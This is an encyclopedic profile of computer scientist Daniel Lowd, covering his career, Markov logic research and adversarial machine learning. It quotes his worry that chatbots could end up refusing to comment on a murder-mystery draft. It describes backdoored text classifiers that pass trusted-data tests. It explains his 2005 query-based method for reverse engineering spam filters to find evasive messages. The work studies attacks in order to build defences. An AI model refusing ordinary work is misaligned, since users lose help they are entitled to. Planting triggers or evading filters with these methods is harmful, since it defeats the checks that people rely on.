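# Daniel Lowd: career and research, from the University of Washington to the University of Oregon

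## Education, academic posts, honours and public role

Daniel Lowd is a professor of computer science at the University of Oregon who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn rules from examples. He has three main bodies of work. With Pedro Domingos, his doctoral adviser at the University of Washington, he developed faster methods for Markov logic, a language that attaches numerical weights to logical statements, and for other probabilistic models. With Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research, he published two papers in 2005 on how spammers can get past filters, and he and his students later built filters that are harder to evade. Since 2018 his group has also attacked programs that read text, and more recently it has traced models' predictions back to the training examples behind them.

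According to his page in the University of Oregon staff directory, Daniel Lowd's two older fields each start by dropping an assumption. Textbook machine learning assumes that examples are unrelated to one another and that future examples will come from the same source as past ones. Statistical relational learning, which includes Markov logic, deals with related examples, such as web pages that link to each other or friends in a social network. Adversarial machine learning studies learning systems that someone is trying to deceive. That person deliberately makes new examples differ from past ones, as when a spammer notices that a filter works and rewrites the message.

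### Classifiers and probabilistic models

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category, such as spam or legitimate email. It uses features, which are measurable properties of the input. In the simplest kind of classifier, each feature has a weight, a number for how strongly it counts for or against the category. Suppose a spam filter checks for three words, "payment" (weight 2), "urgent" (1.5) and "seminar" (−3), and blocks any message whose weights add up to more than 3. A message containing "urgent" and "payment" scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it. Adding "seminar" lowers the score to 0.5, and the message gets through.

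A learning algorithm, rather than a person, sets these weights to fit the training data, a collection of examples usually labelled with the right answer. In The Conversation's *Can Facebook use AI to fight online abuse?* (2018), Lowd gave the example of people who report large numbers of messages containing "urgent", "investment" and "payment" as spam. The algorithm then becomes more likely to label future messages with those words as spam. An attacker can therefore manipulate the filter by changing either the message or the examples the filter learns from.

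A probabilistic model is more general than a classifier. It gives a probability to every possible combination of facts about some situation, and inference means using it to compute the probability of something unknown from what someone has observed. To find the probability that a message is spam given that it contains "urgent", one adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which both are true, then divides by the total for all the combinations in which "urgent" appears:

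P(spam | urgent) = P(spam and urgent) / P(urgent)

Three yes-or-no facts have eight possible combinations, thirty have more than a billion, and a model of a social network may have thousands of such facts. Adding up every combination is then infeasible, and in much of his early research Lowd looked for ways to avoid it.

### From Harvey Mudd to Oregon

Lowd's curriculum vitae of October 2023 is the main source for this account of his career. He studied at Harvey Mudd College in Claremont, California, from 1999 to 2003 and earned a BS in mathematics and computer science with high honours. In the summers he wrote software for companies. At Green Hills Software in 2001, he devised a way to compare two versions of a program in binary form, which cut the time to update code on embedded devices by 90 to 97 per cent.

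Lowd started his first research job before he graduated, working as a research assistant to Jon Herlocker at Oregon State University from June 2002 to September 2003. He ran an independent evaluation of the leading algorithms for collaborative filtering, which recommends things to a person based on other people's ratings. The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for the work through its programme for undergraduate researchers.

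He then moved to the University of Washington in Seattle, where he worked as Domingos's research assistant from September 2003 to August 2009. He received his MS in June 2005 and his PhD in March 2010. Jeff Bilmes, Marina Meila and Mark S. Handcock sat on his doctoral committee. The title of his dissertation, *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Inference in Rich, Statistical Models*, reflects his work with Domingos but not his work on spam, which he had also started as a student.

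That began with an internship at Microsoft Research in the summer of 2004, under Meek. His task was to find out how spammers could modify their messages to evade a filter, and to make evasion harder. *Algorithms that are learning to protect consumers*, a Benefunder profile from his years as an assistant professor, traces his interest in adversarial learning to that summer. According to the profile, he liked having an intelligent opponent to outwit and thought that other machine learning research often overlooked the problem. In 2008 he did a second internship at the SmartDesktop division of Pi Corporation in Seattle, where he worked on recognising what a person is doing at a computer. It led to a short paper with Nicholas Kushmerick in 2009 on sorting desktop activity into projects.

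Lowd joined the University of Oregon in September 2009 as an acting assistant professor, six months before he received his doctorate. He became an assistant professor in June 2010 and an associate professor in September 2017. He has taught machine learning, probabilistic methods for AI and data structures for most of that time.

Lowd became a full professor between October 2023, when his CV listed him as an associate professor, and March 2025, when Oregon State University used the new title in announcing his seminar there on the 14th. Newsweek's *Chatbot Therapy*, from January 2025, calls him an associate professor, which would narrow the gap to about two months, but this is weak evidence because a magazine can easily copy an old biography. The University of Oregon's directory page gives his title as "Professor" in the heading and "Associate Professor" in the biography. The biography is most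 likely out of date, since his departmental home page agrees with the heading.

Lowd spent the 2025–26 academic year on sabbatical. In a November 2025 Bluesky post, he wrote that he was using the time to think and learn, and was not working on a start-up or a book.

### Students and collaborators

Five people had completed doctorates under Lowd by the time of the 2023 CV.

| Student | Dissertation | Completed |
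|---|---|---|
| Shangpu Jiang | *Knowledge Base Refinement and Knowledge Translation with Markov Logic Networks* | Fall 2015 |
| MohamadAli Torkamani | *Robust Large Margin Approaches for Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* | Summer 2016 |
| Amirmohammad Rooshenas | *Learning Tractable Graphical Models* | Winter 2017 |
| Javid Ebrahimi | *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input: An Adversarial Perspective* | Fall 2018 |
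| Jonathan Brophy | *Understanding and Adapting Tree Ensembles: A Training Data Perspective* | Fall 2022 |

The titles match the changes in Lowd's own research quite closely, from Markov logic through robust classifiers to neural networks and training data. Jiang went on to Google, Torkamani to Cambia and Ebrahimi to Visa. Rooshenas did postdoctoral research with Andrew McCallum at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, joined the University of North Carolina at Charlotte as an assistant professor in 2020, and moved to the University of Illinois Chicago in August 2022.

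Lowd also supervised four master's theses between 2011 and 2018. Arash Shamaei wrote the earliest, on fast inference. Igor Burago wrote one in 2014 on automated attacks on compression-based classifiers, and Bharath Kumar Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda wrote one in 2018 on how email spam changes over time. Brophy wrote one on finding spammers in social networks, then stayed for the doctorate.

Lowd has also published with more recent members of his group. Zayd Hammoudeh wrote with him from 2020 on, mostly about attacks on training data and provable defences. The author page *Lowd, Daniel* in ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists two joint papers from 2024, one of them a survey of methods for estimating the influence of training data. Wencong You's papers with Lowd run from 2021 to 2025 and concern attacks on text classifiers. John Heibel and Lowd wrote a 2024 workshop paper on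 attacks against AI programming assistants.

Lowd's main senior collaborators have been Domingos and Dejing Dou. Domingos co-authored 14 of the publications on the CV, from 2005 to 2021, including the 2009 book *Markov Logic: An Interface Layer for AI*. Dou, who was at Oregon with Lowd, co-authored 13, all from 2012 to 2018, and shared the supervision of Jiang and Ebrahimi and two large grants. Jesse Davis and Lowd used decision trees to learn the structure of probabilistic models in a 2010 conference paper and a longer 2014 journal version, and both contributed to a 2021 book chapter on statistical relational learning. Meek co-authored three papers: the two about spam from 2005, and a two-page 2007 workshop paper, *Foundations of Adversarial Machine Learning*, which Domingos also co-authored.

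The bibliography page *Daniel Lowd* has at least 67 papers of his between 2005 and 2025.

### Honours, grants and service

During his doctorate, Lowd held an NSF Graduate Research Fellowship from 2003 to 2006 and a Microsoft Research fellowship, funded by the company's Live Labs, in 2007–08. As a faculty member, he received two research grants. A Google Faculty Research Award in 2013 funded a project on tractable models with hidden variables (a model is tractable if exact inference in it is fast). The Army Research Office's Young Investigator Award in 2015 funded "Inferring Trustworthiness and Deceit with Adversarial Relational Models", a project that combined his two older fields.

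The remaining honours came from conferences. DEXA, a conference on databases and expert systems, gave its 2015 best paper award to Jiang, Lowd and Dou for a paper on matching the vocabularies of different databases. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) named Lowd an outstanding reviewer in 2016. In 2018 COLING, a conference on computational linguistics, chose a paper by Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou on fooling translation systems as an "Area Chair Favorite". The conference accepted 37 per cent of submissions and gave that label to 3.8 per cent.

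Lowd's grants show where the emphasis of his work moved. The amounts come from his CV, and for collaborative projects led elsewhere they cover only the University of Oregon's share.

| Period | Funder | Project | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2014 | Army Research Office | Reasoning from observations to their likeliest explanation | $232,998 |
| 2011–2015 | NSF | Translating and combining knowledge with Markov logic (with Dou) | $495,000 |
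| 2013–2014 | Google | Tractable models with hidden variables | $56,856 |
| 2013–2016 | National Institutes of Health | Social networks and health (with Dou and six others) | $1,500,000 |
| 2014–2016 | NSF | Machine learning against adversarial attacks | $104,997 |
| 2015–2018 | Army Research Office | Trust and deceit in relational models | $357,573 |
| 2016–2020 | DARPA | Automated Media Integrity Assessment | $807,000 |
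| 2020–2024 | DARPA | Reverse Engineering Adversarially Constructed Text (REACT) | $1,555,853 |
| 2023–2028 | NSF | INVITE, on AI in education | $1,109,778 |

From 2014 until INVITE, every entry concerns deception. The Army and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded most of this work, with about $2.7 million over three grants. The media project was a subcontract from the research institute SRI International, under a DARPA media forensics programme called MediFor. Lowd himself led REACT as principal investigator, with Oregon as the lead institution and the University of California, Irvine as subcontractor. Cooper (2021), in *Daniel Lowd Travels Paths of Computer and Information Science*, described what is evidently the same project soon after it began. Lowd planned to study the disguised spam that gets through filters and identify the software that disguised it,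 which would be a clue to who was behind it. Most defences try to improve the filter instead.

INVITE, led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, has a different subject, and by 2025 Lowd was publishing on it. One paper from that year is about whether differential privacy is practical in knowledge tracing, which uses a student's earlier answers to estimate what the student knows. Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one person.

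Lowd was an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* from 2018 to 2020 and has served on the editorial board of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* since 2020. He was an area chair at two of the main machine learning conferences, ICML in 2019 and NeurIPS in 2020, and associate program chair of the 2023 AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the largest general meetings in the field. At Oregon he was the department's director of graduate studies from 2019 to 2021, then helped plan the university's new School of Computer and Data Sciences. In 2020 he sat on the education subcommittee of Oregon's Artificial Intelligence Taskforce.

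### Public statements

Lowd's fullest statement for a general audience is his article in The Conversation, published on 12 June 2018. Facebook had just reported deleting more than 22 million posts that broke its rules on pornography and hate speech, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told Congress that the company would use AI to find such posts. Lowd thought AI could help but could not do the job alone. A classifier is faster than a person reading every comment and more flexible than a search for slurs. But Facebook's moderators applied the rules on hate speech inconsistently and sometimes reversed their own decisions, so a classifier has no stable definition to learn. Abusers also change their habits once a filter starts to catch them, and they can corrupt the training data if enough of them act together. This happened in 2016 to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned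 from the abuse people sent it and began to reply with abuse.

To counter abusers who adapt, Lowd proposed using one AI system to simulate what an abuser might try next and another to learn to detect it. Game theory could then identify the best strategy for each side. To deal with corrupted data, he suggested setting constraints on the system by hand, discarding training examples very unlike the rest, and testing each new model on a separate set of trusted examples.

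His group's later work has weakened that last piece of advice. In a backdoor attack, someone plants training examples that make the model err only when a chosen trigger appears. According to the abstract of *The Manchurian Classifier*, his 2025 seminar at Oregon State University, such models behave normally on standard inputs, so they will pass a test on trusted data. Throwing out odd examples may not help much either, because the same abstract reports that human reviewers could hardly tell the group's planted texts from ordinary ones.

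At the end of the 2018 article, Lowd wrote that even spam filtering had relied on more than good algorithms. New internet standards had made it harder for senders to hide who they were, and the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 had set penalties. Scientific American reprinted the article as *Can Facebook Use AI to Fight Online Abuse?*, and the University of Oregon's *UO professor publishes article on Facebook's AI use* lists the Associated Press and the *Los Angeles Times* among the other outlets that carried it.

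In early 2019 he gave a talk called "When Can We Trust Artificial Intelligence?" at a public event in Eugene, a machine learning meetup at the university, and a middle school in Sisters. He also spoke to the science club in Sisters about algorithms and fake news. That March *The Register*, a technology news site, quoted him in a report on OpenAI's decision to set up a commercial arm. A few days later he was a source for CNN's *Why AI is still terrible at spotting violence online* (2019), after a gunman in New Zealand broadcast a mass murder live on Facebook.

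His more recent remarks are mostly about chatbots. The University of Oregon lists among his media appearances a *Newsweek* article of November 2024 on whether chatbots are safe for children, which followed a teenager's suicide, and another of January 2025 on whether AI will replace therapists. The print version of the January article quoted him as saying that people had found comfort in talking to AI since the ELIZA chatbot 60 years ago, as they do in journaling, prayer or self-help books. He said that none of these replaces a good therapist, but that good therapists are scarce and expensive, and the wrong one may not help. If people find some support by talking to a chatbot, he said, "then I think that's wonderful". His quoted remarks do not address how often chatbots do harm.

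On Bluesky in January 2025, Lowd compared the AI boom to the dot-com years, saying that some new ventures would end up like Pets.com and some like Amazon. That September, he worried that efforts to stop chatbots from supporting self-harm might leave developers with models that "refuse to comment on a draft of a murder mystery novel". He thought it worse that large companies would come to control all language models, since nobody else could afford the liability.

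## Markov logic, Alchemy and fast probabilistic models

When Lowd joined Domingos's group in 2003, AI researchers had two main ways to represent knowledge, logic and probability. First-order logic can state a rule about everyone at once, such as "friends of friends are friends", but a single exception makes the rule false, and most interesting rules about the real world have exceptions. Probabilistic models handle exceptions easily, but an ordinary one covers a fixed list of facts, so a social network of 60 people needs a different model from a network of 50. In *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic*, a review article for *Communications of the ACM*, Domingos and Lowd (2019) argued that most applications need both logic and probability.

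Matthew Richardson and Domingos combined logic and probability in Markov logic, which they described in a 2006 journal article. Lowd's main contribution to it was a much faster way to learn its weights. He also worked on other probabilistic models that give exact answers quickly.

### How a Markov logic network works

A Markov logic network is a set of logical formulas with a weight attached to each. A state of the world that breaks a formula becomes less probable, but not impossible. To apply the network to particular people, one substitutes their names into each formula in every possible way. Each result is a grounding, so "smoking causes cancer" has two groundings for Anna and Bob. The probability of a world x is then

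P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x))

A world is a choice of true or false for every basic fact, such as "Anna smokes". The weight of formula i is wᵢ, and nᵢ(x) is the number of its groundings that are true in world x. The sum Σᵢ runs over all formulas, and exp raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of that sum. Z is the total of these exponentials over all possible worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

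The review uses the example of a network with one formula, R(x) ⇒ S(x), and one constant. If R means "smokes", S means "has cancer" and the constant is Anna, the formula is false only in the world where Anna smokes and does not have cancer. That world has n = 0 and an exponential of 1, while the other three each have n = 1 and an exponential of eʷ, so Z = 3eʷ + 1. With a weight of 1.5, Z is about 14.4.

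| Anna smokes | Anna has cancer | exp(wn) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| No | Yes | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| Yes | Yes | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0.07 |

If Anna smokes, only the last two worlds remain possible, and the probability of cancer is 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), or about 0.82. A weight of 0 would make it 0.5, as if the rule did not exist, and a weight of 5 would make it 0.993. As the weight grows without limit, the probability approaches 1, the certainty of ordinary logic.

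As a side effect, the rule lowers the probability that Anna smokes from 0.5 to 0.38, so it helps to give each basic fact its own weighted formula. Those weights can then account for how common smoking is, and the longer formulas for how facts depend on one another.

A second formula might state that two friends either both smoke or both don't. Because this formula also covers whether Anna and Bob are each a friend of the other and of themselves, there are now eight basic facts about them and 256 possible worlds. Learning that Bob smokes can change the probability that Anna has cancer. The formulas may even contradict each other. In pure logic anything follows from a contradiction, but Markov logic balances the weights of the conflicting formulas.

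The group put its methods into Alchemy, an open-source program. A user writes the formulas and supplies data, and Alchemy learns the weights and answers questions. The 2005 technical report on Alchemy lists Stanley Kok, Parag Singla, Richardson and Domingos, and the 2007 version adds Lowd, Hoifung Poon and M. Sumner. Kok and Domingos had developed a method for learning the formulas themselves, and Poon and Domingos had developed a fast sampling method called MC-SAT, which Lowd later used.

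### Learning the weights

Experts can set weights by hand, but usually an algorithm learns them. It looks for the weights that make the correct predictions as probable as possible given the evidence, and it improves them step by step. For each formula it calculates a slope:

nᵢ − E[nᵢ]

The slope for each formula is the number of its true groundings in the data minus the number expected under the current weights. If the formula holds more often in the data than expected, its weight should rise. The simplest method multiplies every slope by the same small number, the learning rate, and adds the result to the formula's weight.

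In *Markov Logic* (2008), Domingos, Kok and colleagues used a network of 1,000 people to show why a single learning rate fails. "Friends of friends are friends" involves three people at a time, so it has a billion groundings, while "Smoking causes cancer" has 1,000. A rate low enough to keep the first formula's weight from overshooting hardly changes the second's. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned and measure it with a condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest, which is ideally 1.

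Standard remedies try steps of several lengths and compare the results. Each comparison requires the probability of the data, and therefore Z, which is a sum over all possible worlds. For 1,000 people, there are just over a million basic facts about friendship, smoking and cancer, and so more than 2^1,000,000 possible worlds. In *Efficient Weight Learning for Markov Logic Networks* (2007), Lowd and Domingos used methods that require only the expected counts and how the counts vary. They estimated both by sampling worlds with MC-SAT, and five samples per step were enough. The best earlier method, the voted perceptron, used only the most probable world, which can be misleading when many different worlds are plausible.

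One of the methods they adapted, diagonal Newton, divides the slope for each formula by the variance of that formula's count, so formulas whose counts vary more get smaller steps. Its weakness is that it ignores how the counts of different formulas vary together.

Scaled conjugate gradient takes this into account. On an ill-conditioned problem, simpler methods zigzag because each step partly undoes the one before. Conjugate gradient methods choose each new direction so as to keep the progress already made. The ordinary version still needs a search to decide how far to go, but the scaled version calculates the distance α directly:

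α = d·g / (dᵀCd + λ d·d)

Here d is the direction, g is the list of slopes, C is the covariance matrix of the counts, which records how they vary together, and λ keeps the step short where the calculation is unreliable. The algorithm never has to store C, which would be huge, because dᵀCd is the variance of one weighted sum of the counts. It also doesn't need Z to check its progress. Multiplying the step by the new slopes gives a lower bound on the improvement, and if the result is negative, the algorithm rejects the step, adjusts λ and tries again. In their best version, Lowd and Domingos first preconditioned the problem, which means they rescaled it, using the variances from diagonal Newton.

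They tested the methods on two standard datasets.

| | Cora | WebKB |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find citations of the same paper | Sort university web pages into categories |
| Data | 1,295 citations of 132 papers | 4,165 pages with 10,935 links |
| Weights to learn | 6,141 | 10,891 |
| Groundings during learning | Over 3 million | Over 300,000 |
| Condition number (estimate) | Over 600,000 | About 7,000 |
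| Time until the best method led | 15 minutes | 2 minutes |

Preconditioned scaled conjugate gradient was the most accurate method on both datasets, with diagonal Newton close behind. Preconditioning mattered most on Cora, where scaled conjugate gradient did poorly without it. For matching Cora citations, the best method reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.990, where 1 is perfect. The best published result until then was 0.988. The gain was small, but Lowd and Domingos learned all the weights, which was harder than what the earlier researchers did, because they had set the weights for individual words with a simpler model. The gain in speed was larger, about tenfold in some comparisons.

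A year later, Huynh and Mooney (2008), in *Discriminative Structure and Parameter Learning for Markov Logic Networks*, called this the state-of-the-art method for learning weights to predict a chosen relation, but found it less accurate than a method with exact inference on all four of their datasets. The datasets compared variants of tacrine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, on properties such as toxicity. On one of them, Lowd and Domingos's method reached 64.6 per cent accuracy, and the method with exact inference reached 83.5 per cent using the same formulas. The formulas without weights scored 81.6 per cent, so learning weights with approximate inference had made the predictions worse. On another dataset, the gap between the two methods was only 1.5 points.

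Exact inference was possible because each formula mentioned the relation to be predicted only once, so no prediction depended on another. Cora does not meet that condition, because if citations A and B match, and B and C match, then A and C must also match. Linked predictions like these are the main reason to use Markov logic, and they still required approximate inference.

### Extensions and ontology matching

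Lowd and Domingos also tried to extend Markov logic. It allows a world to break some formulas and still be possible, but each formula is either true or false. A formula that requires someone to have five properties is equally false for a person who lacks one and a person who lacks all five. In 2007 Lowd and Domingos introduced recursive random fields, which replace the formulas with smaller Markov logic networks that can contain further networks. A rule can then be partly satisfied, and an algorithm can revise it by adjusting weights. The result resembles a deep neural network, and Domingos and colleagues wrote a year later that learning these models "suffers from the limitations of backpropagation", the standard way of training neural networks.

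Domingos and Lowd collected the group's methods in a 2009 textbook, then updated the account in a 2019 review for a wider audience of computer scientists. The Alchemy project recommends both to new users on its *Tutorial Materials* page.

At Oregon, Lowd applied Markov logic to databases with Shangpu Jiang and Dejing Dou. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that lists the concepts in a field and how they are related. Matching two ontologies means finding which concepts correspond, such as "author" in one and "writer" in the other. In Markov logic, each possible match is a fact to predict, and weighted formulas favour matches that preserve the relationships between concepts. Their prize-winning 2015 DEXA paper, *Ontology Matching with Knowledge Rules*, also used rules about the data. If a rule in one database connects two concepts in the same way as a rule in the other, the concepts probably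 correspond. Lowd's *Publications* page also lists a 2012 paper with Jiang and Dou on correcting an automatically extracted knowledge base, and one from 2016 on translating knowledge between vocabularies.

### The problem of scale

The main objection to Markov logic is that it scales poorly. A rule about three people at a time has a billion groundings for 1,000 people and a trillion for 10,000. Exact inference is usually infeasible, and approximate inference can be slow or wrong. Domingos and Lowd conceded much of this in 2019, writing that inference was even harder in Markov logic than in ordinary probabilistic models because the networks are often very large and full of loops.

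Researchers have answered the objection with programs that save memory and time without changing the language. Singla and Domingos's LazySAT creates groundings only when it needs them. Most possible facts are false (most people did not write most papers), so most groundings are true by default and the program can leave them out of memory. Tuffy, a later alternative to Alchemy, keeps groundings in a database and handles larger problems.

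Lifted inference saves even more computation by treating interchangeable individuals as a group. If nothing distinguishes one person from another, a single calculation covers them all, and a million people can take no longer than a few hundred. But evidence about individuals makes them different, and most practical problems include plenty of it. Tractable Markov logic guarantees fast inference by allowing only models that divide things into classes and parts. Probabilistic soft logic makes the calculation easier by letting facts be partly true, but many weak pieces of independent evidence then do not add up to strong evidence.

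The faster methods only partly resolve the objection, because they either depend on symmetries that real data tends to break or restrict what a user can express. The 2019 review still listed more efficient inference among the most important directions for research.

### Models built for exact inference

In the other half of his doctoral work, Lowd accepted restrictions on his models from the start. Exact inference in an ordinary probabilistic model is, in the worst case, as hard as counting the solutions to a large logical puzzle, and nobody knows a fast general method. The usual substitute is Gibbs sampling, which starts from a random world, repeatedly redraws one fact in light of the others, and counts how often the queried fact is true. It can take a long time to give good answers, and it is hard to tell when it has run long enough. If experts have written the model by hand, there may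 be no alternative, but an algorithm that learns a model from data can look for one in which exact inference is fast.

Lowd and Domingos (2005), in *Naive Bayes Models for Probability Estimation*, began with a very simple kind. A naive Bayes mixture divides the data into clusters and treats all the variables as independent within each cluster:

P(x) = Σ_c P(c) Πᵢ P(xᵢ | c)

P(c) is the share of cases in cluster c, P(xᵢ | c) is the probability of the value xᵢ within that cluster, and Π denotes the product of these probabilities. To calculate a probability for two variables out of 500, one leaves the other 498 out of the product, because the probabilities of each variable's possible values add up to 1. The computation time depends only on the number of clusters and the number of variables in the question.

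With enough clusters, such a mixture can approximate any distribution. For a letter-recognition dataset with 26 classes, the learning algorithm used more than 600 clusters. Across 50 datasets, the mixtures fitted new data better than Bayesian networks (a standard kind of probabilistic model) on 23, and most differences were small. The mixtures never took more than 3 milliseconds on average to answer questions about one to five variables with no other evidence. Even the quickest Gibbs sampling on the Bayesian networks was at least 100 times slower. On the Musk dataset, the Bayesian network was clearly the better model, yet the mixture answered these questions more accurately, probably because the sampler had not run for long enough. The mixtures did worse when the evidence covered all but a few variables. Gibbs sampling then has little left to sample, and it beat the mixtures on most datasets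 when the question concerned a single variable.

Arithmetic circuits allow much richer models. A circuit is a set of additions and multiplications that computes probabilities, and it saves work by reusing results, much as a(b + c + d) needs one multiplication where ab + ac + ad needs three. The time to answer a question is proportional to the number of connections in the circuit. Lowd and Domingos, in *Learning Arithmetic Circuits* (2008), therefore built this number into the score that their learning algorithm tries to maximise:

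score = log P(T | C) − kₑ nₑ(C) − kₚ nₚ(C)

The first term measures how well circuit C fits the training data T. The others subtract a penalty kₑ for each of the nₑ connections and kₚ for each of the nₚ parameters. The algorithm starts with all variables independent, and at each step adds the dependence that improves the score most. Two dependences may improve the fit equally but add very different numbers of connections, in which case the algorithm picks the one with the smaller penalty. It updates the existing circuit at each step, since building a new one for every candidate would take too long.

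They compared the circuits with Bayesian networks on records of visits to a shop's website (KDD Cup), visits to Microsoft's website (MSWeb) and film ratings (EachMovie). The circuit times below are for the faster of two learning methods.

| Dataset | Variables | Circuit, time per question | Gibbs sampling, shortest run | Gibbs sampling, longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD Cup | 65 | 0.198 s | 1.46 s | 1,124 s |
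| MSWeb | 294 | 0.115 s | 1.89 s | 1,556 s |
| EachMovie | 500 | 0.162 s | 7.22 s | 3,912 s |

The Bayesian networks fitted the data about as well as the circuits or slightly better. But the circuits gave more accurate answers than even the longest sampling runs, except when the question involved very few variables. These circuits took 3 to 22 hours to train, compared with about 3 minutes for the networks. The extra training time is worthwhile for a model that will answer many questions.

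At Oregon, Lowd continued this work with his student Rooshenas. In 2013 they extended the method to Markov networks, which underlie Markov logic. They then worked on sum-product networks, which Poon and Domingos had introduced in 2011. These networks are closely related to arithmetic circuits. Their sums combine clusters of similar cases, and their products combine independent groups of variables. Existing methods learned them by repeated clustering, which finds natural groups well but can miss direct links between variables. In a grid of 36 variables where each affects its neighbours, a clustering algorithm would have to find exactly the right 64 clusters to separate one part of the grid from another.

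In *Learning Sum-Product Networks with Direct and Indirect Variable Interactions* (2014), Rooshenas and Lowd clustered the data at the upper levels of the network and learned arithmetic circuits at the lower ones. Their method, ID-SPN, had a better average fit to new data than the leading clustering method on all 20 datasets, which had between 16 and 1,556 variables. It did significantly better than unrestricted Bayesian networks on 13 datasets and significantly worse on 4. This was a stronger result than in 2008, when fast inference had meant a slightly worse fit.

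Lowd and Rooshenas released their methods as free software called Libra. *The Libra Toolkit for Probabilistic Models* (2015) describes more than twenty commands for learning models and answering questions with them. At the time, Libra was the only open-source package that supported arithmetic circuits. It could not yet learn from data with missing values.

Tractable models remain an active, specialised field, now usually called probabilistic circuits. Other software has become more widely used than Libra, and *DeeProb-kit* (2022) describes a library called SPFlow as the most used. The test data has stayed in use longer, and *Bayesian Structure Scores for Probabilistic Circuits* (2023) uses 20 benchmark datasets with the same range of 16 to 1,556 variables. Lowd has moved on to other topics, and the last paper about tractable models among the selected publications on his website dates from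 2016.

Markov logic has declined more. By 2026, large neural networks had taken over most of the language tasks that Domingos's group once used it for, such as extracting facts from text. The 2019 review had already acknowledged that deep learning was competitive or dominant on a growing number of problems. It described Markov logic as still useful where people know a good deal about a problem's structure, sometimes enough to write a competitive model without training data.

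## Attacks on spam filters with Christopher Meek, and classifiers built to resist them

By 2004 spammers were adding innocent words to their messages and disguising suspicious ones, as in "vi@gra". Each new trick made filters less effective until someone rebuilt them by hand. Domingos and four colleagues at the University of Washington looked for a way to automate this work. Their paper, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004), treated filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs and gains.

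They used a naive Bayes filter, which weights each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate email. The spammer moves first and finds the smallest changes that will get each message past the filter. The filter then adapts by working out which spam messages the spammer could have turned into each incoming message, and taking their probabilities into account. On a collection of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, it missed all 481. The adapted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate email.

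These results assume that the spammer knows every weight in the filter and that each side knows the other's costs. Dalvi and colleagues thought this unlikely in practice and left incomplete information for later work. Lowd studied the spammer's side of that problem with Meek at Microsoft Research that summer.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker in Lowd and Meek (2005), *Adversarial Learning*, cannot see the filter's weights but can open an account behind it, send test messages and see which ones it blocks. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. Reconstructing the whole filter is unnecessary. The attacker only wants a message that gets through and is as close as possible to the ideal sales pitch. Lowd and Meek measured closeness with a cost function:

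a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ|

Here x⁰ is the ideal message, x is the altered one, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name, for instance, should cost more than removing most other words. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that classifier c accepts, written c(x) = 0:

MAC(c, a) = min { a(x) : c(x) = 0 }

Suppose the ideal message is the one from the earlier three-word example, which contains "urgent" and "payment" and scores just above the filter's threshold. If every change costs 1, the minimal adversarial cost is 1, since the attacker can add "seminar", which has a negative weight, or remove "urgent" or "payment". If removing "payment" would ruin the offer and cost 5, the minimal cost is still 1, because the attacker can add "seminar" or remove "urgent" instead.

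Lowd and Meek called the task adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. A type of classifier is ACRE learnable, for a given type of cost function, if some algorithm always finds a lowest-cost accepted message within a limited number of queries. That number must grow no faster than polynomially with the number of features and the lengths of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting messages. If the algorithm only guarantees a cost at most k times the minimum, the type of classifier is ACRE k-learnable.

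Some classifiers are hard to beat by this standard. Suppose a filter accepts only two messages and the attacker knows the one that suits them less. The filter's answers don't help the attacker find the other, so the attacker must guess it by luck or try an exponential number of combinations. But many spam filters at the time were linear classifiers, like the three-word filter, and Lowd and Meek proved that these are much easier to beat.

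### Why linear classifiers are vulnerable

When the features vary continuously, like sums of money in fraud detection, the attacker starts with the blocked example and changes its features one at a time to match the accepted one, until the classifier's answer flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. The attacker adjusts that feature in smaller and smaller steps to get very close to the boundary between the two answers, then moves a known distance away from it. From there, the attacker changes each of the other features in turn and measures how much it must change before the answer flips again. A feature with a larger weight needs a smaller change, so these measurements give the relative weights.

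The lowest-cost attack then changes only one feature, the one with the highest ratio of weight to cost, |wᵢ|/aᵢ. Because the score is a sum, changing any other feature would move it less for the same cost. The measurements are approximate, so the attack's cost is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum. The attacker can make ε arbitrarily small by sending more queries.

Words are harder for the attacker, who can't approach the boundary in small steps because a message either contains a word or doesn't. Lowd and Meek proved that finding out whether a given word ever affects the answer is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general. Their proof uses another problem in that class, subset sum, which asks whether some of the integers in a list add up to exactly t. One can build a filter with those integers as its weights, t as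 its threshold, and one extra word with a weight between 0 and 1. The extra word can change the answer only if the weights of the other words in a message add up to exactly t, so finding out whether it matters also solves the subset sum problem.

An attacker can do well without this knowledge. Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts from the accepted message and lists its differences from the ideal spam. It undoes any single change that it can undo without getting the message blocked, and it replaces two changes with one wherever the message still gets through. If every change is equally bad for the attacker, then once neither step is possible, the message has at most twice as many changes as necessary. Otherwise, another accepted message would have fewer than half as many changes, and those changes would have to be more than twice as effective on average. The best of them would then achieve more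 than the two weakest changes in the current message combined, so the algorithm would already have replaced those two with it.

### The test on Hotmail messages

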